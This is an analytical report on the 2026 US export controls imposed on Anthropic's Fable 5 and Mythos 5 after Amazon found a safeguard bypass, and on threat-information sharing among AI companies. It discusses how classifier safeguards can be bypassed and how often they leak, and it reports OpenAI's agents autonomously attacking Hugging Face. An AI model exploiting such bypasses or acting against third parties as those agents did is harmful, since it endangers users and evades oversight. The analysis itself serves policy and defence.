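Anthropic closed the models to everyone less than five hours after receiving the letter. It could in theory have reopened Fable to customers who promised to let only Americans use it, but setting that up would have taken time, and a customer's false promise might have exposed Anthropic to penalties.

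The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein notes that restricting access could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Politicians abroad took the shutdown as a warning about depending on American companies. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Nolan reports that Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a "wake-up call". The order made no exception for allies, and because Anthropic already barred users in China, most of the foreigners who lost lawful access were in friendly countries.

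### A return in two stages

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks ended on Tuesday, 16 June, without a solution. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible with present methods. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access, including a way to judge which future bypasses were dangerous.

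Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply it to organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, reportedly more than 100. The letter also removed the licence requirement for those organisations' foreign employees, according to a quotation in Tech Policy Press. In practice, the government replaced a restriction based on each user's nationality with approval of whole organisations, which Anthropic could enforce.

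Mythos 5 returned first, even though it was the more dangerous version and had fewer safeguards. It had few users, and officials could check a list of them. Anthropic put Fable 5's audience at hundreds of millions, so the model's safety depended on its safeguards, and Anthropic had to improve them before the government would lift the controls.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 in a similar way, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Testing can apply the same standard to every model, but the government had published no criteria for choosing customers.

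The Commerce Department removed the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). No law required such approval before 12 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

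### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did on their marketplaces

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, and the licence requirement named two Anthropic models. No similar letter to Amazon, Google or Microsoft has become public. Such letters are confidential, so one may exist, but the government had no obvious need to send one.

The models went offline on the cloud marketplaces too. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored its own app and API first, and said it would re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Anthropic didn't explain in its posts who had switched the models off on each cloud. Going by the usual hosting arrangements, it could probably stop serving them on Foundry without Microsoft's help, because it ran them there itself. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, the providers run Claude on machines they control, so Anthropic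 would have needed their cooperation, or at least a technical means of withdrawing the model that they had agreed to in advance.

A cloud provider with a copy of Fable 5 could physically have kept serving it, but had little reason to defy both its supplier and an order it knew about. The law firm Greenberg Traurig nonetheless advised companies to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the two models through managed services or secondary platforms.

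The order also raised a question about cloud providers' foreign engineers. If releasing weights to a foreign national is the clearest case of a deemed export, it should matter whether these engineers can read the weights stored on their employer's machines. It is not publicly known whether the department asked Anthropic about these engineers, or whether any provider moved staff off work involving such access in June.

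One letter to the developer was therefore enough to take the models offline on its own service and three marketplaces. If Anthropic had refused to comply, officials could have sent letters to the cloud providers that operate the machines. Neither kind of letter would work against a developer that publishes its weights. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where a physical chokepoint exists, and for a hosted model the servers provide one.

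### How serious was the finding?

People who had seen or heard about Amazon's report described it in very different terms.

| Source | Description of the finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Government | David Sacks, a White House adviser, compared its effect to "the operability of a cyber weapon" | The government published no technical evidence |
| Anthropic | A narrow bypass that revealed minor flaws other models could also find | It ran the comparison itself and wanted its product back on sale |
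| Amazon | Its public statement did not describe the finding | Accounts of Jassy's concerns come from unnamed sources |
| Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security | The researchers asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask | Anthropic gave her the report |

Anthropic supported its description with tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable, could find the same flaws. Anthropic then tried eight models on the one case in which Fable had written code to exploit a flaw. All eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, produced the same demonstration.

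If these results are right, the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker nothing new. But the same bypass might still have drawn more dangerous answers from Fable on a harder target. An official told Axios that other models were no threat of this kind because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. On that view, a small flaw in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's, because it could expose more dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Independent testers would have to try the technique on harder targets to settle the point, and no such test has become public.

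The design of the safeguards helps to explain the disagreement. Small AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers, and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A minor bypass gets an answer from inside that margin, which is probably harmless. A narrow harmful bypass gets one dangerous kind of help, and a universal bypass gets a whole range of it. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor, meaning that the safeguards had missed something they were supposed to block, but the answer would probably do no harm.

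Anthropic's first public statement, on 12 June, made the finding sound slightly milder than its later one did. It described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but did not mention that Fable had also written code exploiting one of them, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. Anthropic may have left this out in haste, since it published the first statement within hours of the letter, and later tests suggest that the code was unremarkable. Still, a government official reading the first statement could reasonably have felt that the company was playing the matter down.

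Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a less powerful Claude model to attack a machine with ransomware in a demonstration that week. He argued that withdrawing Fable would not eliminate such abilities. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), was less sympathetic to Anthropic. He said that a company which describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it.

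The government may have had information that it didn't share. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks. If the suspicion was correct, it would explain the urgency far better than the published details do. But if the bypass only allowed what cheaper models already do without a bypass, even a hostile group would have gained little from it.

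Anthropic resolved the dispute by training a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure doesn't cover other techniques, and someone who kept trying Amazon's might still get through. If 1 percent of attempts succeeded, each independently of the others, 100 attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through lack the detail an attacker needs. A user with dozens of blocked requests would also stand out, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for such patterns.

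When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same code. So even with the fix that ended the ban, users may still be able to get what Amazon's researchers got, from a model the government never restricted. The new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the Commerce Department banned a model whose safeguards its own experts considered extraordinarily strong.

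On the public evidence, the finding looks minor and a worldwide shutdown looks disproportionate. The best argument for the order concerns Anthropic's response to the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the bypass or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Officials who had known about the bypass for a day could not easily verify Anthropic's reassurances, and a pause of a few days would have harmed Anthropic much less than losing 18 days did.

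### Why would Amazon report a product it sells?

Amazon had a lot to lose from a ban because it held a large stake in Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts the stake at 14.7 percent after the IPO, up from the roughly 9 percent calculated from the original prospectus. The shares have no voting rights. Amazon also earns fees when it resells Claude. Cloud providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar customers spent on Claude through them in 2025, according to an analysis in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

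Amazon might have gained something as a competitor from a few weeks without Fable, but probably not enough to offset the damage to its investment. It keeps all the revenue from its Nova models and only a fee on Claude, so a customer who switched from Fable to Nova would be more profitable if both models cost about the same to run. But most of Fable's customers had an easier replacement in Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout.

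Several facts support the view that Amazon acted in good faith. It told Anthropic about the bypass, reportedly before anyone at Amazon told the government. Jassy raised concerns about every developer's models, which suggests he was not singling out a rival. Amazon also had its own reason to worry as a host, because banks and public agencies keep their data on its machines and would be obvious targets for attackers using Fable. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

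The main reason for suspicion is how quickly the matter escalated. Fable had been on sale for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had at most two days to respond to the finding. Jassy also went to a cabinet member, although CAISI, which tests models for the government, would have been a more natural recipient of a technical report. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew that Anthropic and the administration were on bad terms. Whatever he intended, he could have foreseen that officials might overreact. But if White House officials did send him to Bessent, they chose the channel.

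Amazon has said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private. It has not confirmed whether officials asked it to test Fable, what Jassy recommended, or whether it warned Anthropic before telling the government. Nobody has named the other companies that called. If some of them compete with Anthropic and have no stake in it, their motives deserve more attention than Amazon's.

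Amazon's influence in this affair came from its access to the White House, not from its data centres. Its researchers found the bypass by using a product on public sale, which an independent security researcher could also have done. But an independent researcher could not have raised it on a call with the White House two days after the launch, as Amazon did.

### Judging the next report

When Amazon found the bypass, the industry had no shared way to rate its severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* proposes scoring each bypass on four criteria.

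| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow purpose | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

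By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low for breadth and low for capability gain, because weaker models matched it. The other two scores depend on unpublished details of the technique. A bypass that anyone could repeat might therefore get a mixed score even if it revealed nothing dangerous. The draft doesn't yet explain how to combine the four scores into one rating.

Anthropic has also promised to notify the government when it identifies significant bypasses and to share new safeguards for independent testing. Outside researchers can submit bypasses through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and a new team is to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic would begin countermeasures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it had confirmed their severity. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed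 to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

These arrangements cover the severity of a bypass better than the order in which people should act. Amazon's report would have caused less trouble if everyone had known how long a finder should wait before going to the government, and whether officials had to hear the developer's answer before acting. People who find ordinary software flaws often give the maker about 90 days before they publish. A developer can change a hosted model's safeguards much faster, so a suitable wait might be a week or two, unless attackers are already using the bypass.

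Companies that score bypasses of their competitors' models also have a conflict of interest. A provider could rate a flaw in a rival's model as severe and a similar flaw in its own as minor. CAISI could reduce this problem by confirming the scores of serious cases. It already tests models from Amazon's main competitors and had examined Fable's safeguards before the controls ended, but it would need enough staff to answer within days.

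None of this binds the Commerce Department, which can still send another letter without notice. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar actions could occur again. Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. Days before the order, Amodei published an essay calling for such a power, with protection against political favouritism.

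Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make developers less open with the government about their models. It could also discourage companies from telling the government about flaws they find in other developers' models. A cloud provider that resells a model now knows that a single conversation with an official can lead to the model's removal from its own marketplace for weeks. Next time, it may tell only the developer, or wait until it is certain, even when the flaw is dangerous and officials should hear of it quickly.

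## Sharing threat information among competing companies

An attacker who fails to break into one AI developer can try the same method on another. A warning from the first developer might stop the second attempt, but it would also help a competitor, so the first developer has some reason to keep quiet.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI developers, distinguishes sharing information from reporting incidents in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Companies share information when they voluntarily tell each other or the government what they have learned, preferably before anything goes wrong. Reporting means formally notifying an authority of a particular event, usually because a rule requires it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report.

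### Why each company does better by keeping quiet

Suppose two developers each discover one threat a month that also endangers the other. Sharing a discovery sets the finder back 2 units, in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment, and benefits its rival by 6. In any given month, each developer does better by withholding its discovery, whatever the other does, even though each would gain 4 if both shared. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever sharing harms the finder and helps the rival by a larger amount.

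| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | Both gain 4 | A loses 2, B gains 6 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 6, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

If company B shares threat information, company A gets 6 by withholding its own and only 4 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets nothing by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. Each company is therefore better off withholding whatever the other does, so both withhold and get nothing, although they would get 4 each if both shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

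The two companies will meet again next month, which changes the calculation. Let *d* be how much a company values a gain next month compared with the same gain now. Suppose each company shares until the other withholds, and then never shares again. Sharing every month is worth

4 + 4*d* + 4*d*² + … = 4 ÷ (1 − *d*),

while withholding brings 6 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if 4 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 6, which means that *d* must be one third or more. In general, the threshold is the cost of sharing divided by the benefit to the rival, here 2 ÷ 6.

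Almost any company that expects to be in business next month values that month at more than a third of the current one, which is the threshold for sharing to be worthwhile. But this threshold assumes that each company notices at once when the other withholds information, which is unrealistic because neither knows what the other has discovered. If a company can withhold for two months before its rival notices, the threshold rises to about 0.58. Even when sharing would benefit both companies, they can go on withholding indefinitely if neither expects the other to share, so someone has to get them started.

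### Changing the costs and benefits

Legal protection lowers the cost of sharing, and if it halves that cost from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to one sixth. If the risk of lawsuits raises the cost to 5, the threshold becomes five sixths, and a company in financial trouble might well stop sharing. Above a cost of 6, the two companies together lose more than they gain from each warning.

Sharing warnings anonymously makes it less embarrassing for a company to report a flaw, because nobody can tell which company had it. But anonymity also makes reciprocity harder to enforce, because companies can't tell which rivals never contribute. A neutral intermediary can solve this by recording who sent each warning, removing the name before passing it on, and excluding members that only receive warnings.

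An intermediary also lets one warning reach many companies. In a group of six, suppose each member loses 2 a month by sharing a discovery and can receive five others worth 6 each. A member that shares then gains a net 28 a month, while one that withholds gets 30 until the intermediary excludes it. If exclusion takes a month, sharing is worthwhile for any member that values the next month at least a fifteenth as much as the present one. Without the power to exclude, the others could punish a free rider only by ending their own exchange, which would be against their interests.

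AI companies have several such arrangements, existing or proposed.

| Channel | Participants | What they exchange | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers | Safeguard bypasses, threats, dangerous capabilities | In use since 2025 |
| AI information sharing and analysis centre | AI companies and government | Threats to AI systems | Apparently still a proposal |
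| Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse | AI developers, software makers, essential services, federal agencies | Software flaws and repairs | Launched in July 2026 |
| Classified briefings | Officials and company staff with security clearances | Secret intelligence about attackers | Voluntary, with little public information |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later, so the three largest cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are all members. In March 2025 the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern" (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Weaknesses include safeguard bypasses and ways to corrupt training data. Information about threats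 includes the identity of attackers and the technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

The Forum had begun with information that was easier to share because Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing it anyway. When Anthropic published several bypasses, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies.

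The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, that members have exchanged details of security flaws, collections of bypasses and improved safety procedures under the agreement. The Forum says this has led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their most valuable findings or mainly things they would soon have published. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so it is unclear whether or how anyone enforces it.

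Members may use what they receive only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting attacks, testing models and repairing flaws in their own systems. This should reassure a developer that rivals won't use its warnings to plan their products. The restriction is hard to enforce for information about capabilities of concern. If Anthropic tells Google that an unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into computers, Google also learns how far Anthropic's research has advanced, and its managers can't forget this when they plan their next model.

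A cloud provider can use warnings about attacks to protect the data centres where it hosts other developers' models. Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI are not members of the Forum. Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 would have fitted the agreement's first category, but there is no public evidence that Amazon shared it through the Forum.

### The proposed AI centre and classified briefings

Banking, electricity and other industries have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect warnings from their members and distribute them. A bipartisan group of senators suggested in 2024 that AI might need one too, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security.

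Such a centre could admit smaller developers, independent cloud providers and the hospitals or banks that use AI models. It would reach many more potential victims than the Forum does, but its members would have less reason to trust one another with details of a dangerous bypass. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) advised a House subcommittee to strengthen existing channels, which he thought would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Meserole has a stake in this advice because he directs the Frontier Model Forum, one of those channels. Still, the Forum took nearly two years after its founding to reach a signed agreement among a handful of companies, and a larger centre would probably need at least as long.

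It is also unclear which agency would be the centre's main partner. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that recommended giving AI companies the same status as power and water companies, with CISA in charge of the government's side. That status would entitle them to federal services and tools. By November, however, the White House had left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without the agency.

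Classified briefings can give companies information they could not discover alone, such as which foreign intelligence service is trying to steal a model. The June national security memorandum offers this kind of help to willing companies. CSET notes that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because sharing it would reveal how the government got it. Even when officials can brief a company, the person who attends may be unable to pass the details on. A security chief might learn that spies have found a way into a certain make of network switch, but only be able to tell engineers without clearances to replace the switches, without explaining why.

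Agencies can avoid some of these difficulties by sharing practical advice from their own secure facilities, as CSET suggests, without revealing what they know about a particular attacker. Companies also have information to offer in return, and CSET cites Microsoft, which works with OpenAI to monitor attackers' activity. Briefing a cloud provider can be especially useful because the provider can change the defences of thousands of customers at once, including developers too small to employ anyone with a security clearance.

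### The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days, until early July 2026, to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteered. The order, as published in the Federal Register, required the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, nearly two weeks late.

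Gold Eagle is meant to handle the large number of software flaws that AI models now find. Its staff check whether a reported flaw is real and whether it is a duplicate. They then send it to the software's maker through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA uses to disclose flaws, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws are most urgent and help to fix them, as Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026).

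Removing duplicate reports could save a great deal of work. Suppose three AI developers scan the same open-source program and all find the same 40 flaws. The volunteers who maintain the program would get 120 reports, many of them worded differently, and have to work out which ones matched. A clearinghouse could send them 40 reports, with the most serious flaws first.

Developers have less reason to withhold a software flaw than a way to bypass their own safeguards. The flaw is usually in someone else's software, so reporting it doesn't embarrass the developer that found it and may even advertise its model. The software's maker has more to fear, because a leak from the clearinghouse could give attackers a list of unrepaired flaws. The Pentagon's involvement raises the same conflict of interest as the NSA's role in testing models, so participants will want to know which officials can see those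 flaws.

The White House declined to name the companies taking part in Gold Eagle, but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said they include developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Three days after the launch, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how a company would join or how the government would protect sensitive information. It also said that bank regulators might later cite Gold Eagle when they judge how well a bank handles software flaws. A bank might then find it hard to stay out, even though participation is voluntary.

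Cloud providers can take part in Gold Eagle both as operators of essential systems and as developers of AI models. The order doesn't require them to report flaws in their own services, so Gold Eagle may do little about cloud flaws that never become public.

### Legal protection under the 2015 Act

When companies exchange information about attacks, customers might sue over personal data in the exchange, regulators might use a report against the company that sent it, and cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law. Congress reduced these legal risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and with each other.

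The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's internet address or a description of a software flaw, and "defensive measures" for stopping an attack. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes its protections. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from certain lawsuits over monitoring their systems and sharing information. Competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law, and journalists and rivals can't get it through freedom-of-information requests. A company that shares information keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege. The Act also limits how federal agencies use what they receive and overrides conflicting state laws.

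The antitrust exemption does not allow competitors to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or exchange customer lists. Two cloud providers can tell each other which internet address an attacker is using, but they can't use the Act to compare their customers in general.

The Act also doesn't clearly cover some of the information that the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen matters for public safety, but it isn't a cyber threat indicator. A safeguard bypass could be one if it exposes a computer system to attack, though a lawyer might hesitate to classify it that way if it only produces dangerous text. The Forum built its own legal arrangements for such exchanges, and Meserole has asked the government to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

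The Act expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) warned that companies had lost its protections against liability, antitrust claims, public disclosure and regulators' use of shared information. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. After a second, shorter lapse, President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. It ran until 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

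Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law, or had contracts with each other that still applied. The lapse also lasted only six weeks, which is too short to show what would happen if the protections ended for good. Companies can tolerate some legal uncertainty for a month or two, but they are unlikely to build a new system for sharing information if the law protecting that sharing may expire before the system is finished.

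In September 2026 Congress extended the Act again, to 11 December. *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the responsible committee, as the main obstacle to a longer renewal, because he wants changes to address free-speech concerns. It also quotes industry associations, which say Gold Eagle depends on the Act and would be "fundamentally at risk" without it.

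The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and cover AI used for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep this provision. But in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, by 50 votes to 46, because of disputes over Iran and military spending. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain because Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

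In early December the Act was days from expiring. Congress was negotiating a temporary funding law to last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Earlier funding laws had extended the Act, so another short extension is plausible.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer, that is about 16 billion tokens, far less than the trillions used to train a frontier model from scratch but plenty for the later training that teaches a model how to reason and respond.

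The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account. A busy programmer could use that many in a few weeks, so most of the accounts might have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic had to notice that thousands of them belonged together. If the operators had divided the same accounts equally among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company would have seen only 8,000 of them and had less evidence that they were connected.

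This gives the three rivals a good reason to share information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that in April the companies were doing so through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such campaigns. The companies have not published what they exchanged. Payment details, internet addresses and patterns of questions would probably be most useful, because they would help another company find the same operators among its own customers.

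The campaigns also involved middlemen. In a February letter, OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies were getting around its restrictions through networks of unauthorised resellers and "third-party routers", which pass requests on to a model. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter. A developer that closes a reseller's account may cut off many ordinary customers along with a distiller, and both can probably find another reseller without much trouble.

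What a cloud provider could see depends on how the requests reached the model.

| Route | What the cloud provider could see |
|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | Heavy use of the developer's rented chips, but not which customers caused it |
| A cloud marketplace | The customer's account, payments and amount of use, and sometimes the prompts and answers |
| A relay server rented from a cloud provider | Who rented the server and how much traffic it sent, but normally not the encrypted requests |
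| Conversation records bought from a reseller | Nothing unusual, because real users held the conversations |

On Amazon's Bedrock, where Anthropic can't read the prompts, Amazon would have to look for distillation itself or let Anthropic's detection software run on Amazon's machines. Amazon could close suspicious accounts, but investigating them would cost it money, and it earns a fee on Claude's sales, including sales to distillers it hasn't caught. Its stake in Anthropic gives it some reason to act anyway.

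Buying conversation records is the hardest of these methods to stop. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought records of conversations held through legitimate accounts. A developer that checks every customer's identity would still approve these users, because they are who they claim to be. It would have to find out afterwards who sold the records.

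On 8 September the NSA and other American agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on distillation. That month Anthropic separately accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a news report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to one campaign by Alibaba. That would be more than nine times the total it attributed to three companies in February. According to the same summary, the accused laboratories also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys.

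It is unclear from the larger numbers whether sharing worked, because the campaigns may have grown, or the companies may have become better at recognising them, partly thanks to information from one another. Anthropic made the attributions itself, and China rejects the accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall. Nor can the number of exchanges, which is evidence of heavy use of Claude, be used to work out how much that use improved a rival's model.

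The legal position is also uncertain. The 2015 Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. That exclusion may cover someone who opens an account honestly and trains a model on the answers, but it clearly doesn't cover someone who uses stolen access keys. Meserole asked for guidance specifically on distillation. A joint effort by three large developers to cut off competitors could also look like a boycott if the security reason turned out to be weak.

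### The attack on Hugging Face

The distillation campaigns gave American developers a common opponent. In July 2026, one of these developers had to tell others about its own failure, which usually does a company more harm than sharing information about a common opponent.

OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published fuller reports on 26 August.

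The victim had therefore told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. Until then, OpenAI could not have shared that finding under any agreement. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped more during the first week than a new channel for sharing information with its rivals.

After 20 July, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement was a suitable way to warn other developers, who could then have checked whether their own agents had done anything similar, because it covers dangerous autonomy in models. But Hugging Face was not a member, so the agreement gave the company no right to a warning. Gold Eagle, launched the day after the attack ended, deals with software flaws. It could help repair a flaw the agents had used, but it wasn't designed to identify whose agents they were.

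A cloud provider might have been able to trace the attack sooner. If the agents were running in a rented data centre, the provider could have matched the internet addresses in Hugging Face's records to the customer using them. It probably would not have noticed the attack on its own, because AI developers routinely download models and data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face would first have had to find the right provider, and the provider would have needed a legal basis for naming its customer. The provider could more easily have passed the complaint to the customer and asked for an explanation.

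A duty to report would need a carefully chosen deadline. If a rule had given OpenAI 72 hours from the end of the attack, the deadline would have passed on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its role. If the 72 hours had begun when OpenAI identified its agents, OpenAI would have had until 23 July, but a company could then delay its report by investigating slowly. The Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. Microsoft's first theory of the 2023 breach, for example, was mistaken. An authority could therefore require a brief notice at once and a full explanation later.

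### Do shared standards favour the largest companies?

The Forum's members are among the richest companies in the industry, and they use the information they share to write guidance for other companies. Their information-sharing agreement has helped them develop data for testing models and recommended practices for handling dangerous questions. The Forum also contributes to formal technical standards, so a small developer may later have to meet a standard based on attacks it was never told about. If customers or regulators treat the members' practices as the minimum, a start-up may also be unable to afford the staff needed to follow them.

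Keeping the group small improves security, because a collection of working bypasses is valuable to attackers and each new member could leak it. The largest developers also get little in return from a company that rarely discovers anything. In the earlier example, suppose a small developer's discoveries are worth only 1 a month to a large one. The large developer still gives up 2 by sharing its own, so it loses 1 every month, however much it values the future.

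A group that admits only useful partners leaves out the companies that most need help. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but will begin with other frontier developers. Classified briefings similarly favour companies that can afford staff with clearances. Large companies support helping weaker organisations in principle. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter in August calling for tools, money and practical support for critical infrastructure with small budgets. Companies give up much less by signing a letter than by giving a competitor their best information about attacks.

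Security concerns about distillation can be hard to separate from commercial interest. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, which is dangerous, but it may also compete with the original at a lower price. Computer Weekly notes that the American developers complaining about distillation have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to produce early training data for its own. Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so using it differs from gaining access to a model through fraudulent accounts. A standard that treated all distillation as an attack would ignore that difference.

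The Forum could reduce its members' advantage by publishing each bypass once they had fixed it, perhaps after a few months. It already publishes some of its general guidance. Urgent warnings can't wait that long, but cloud providers could pass them on to smaller developers, most of which already rent computers from them and have a security contact there. These developers would then depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell competing models, to decide what they need to know.

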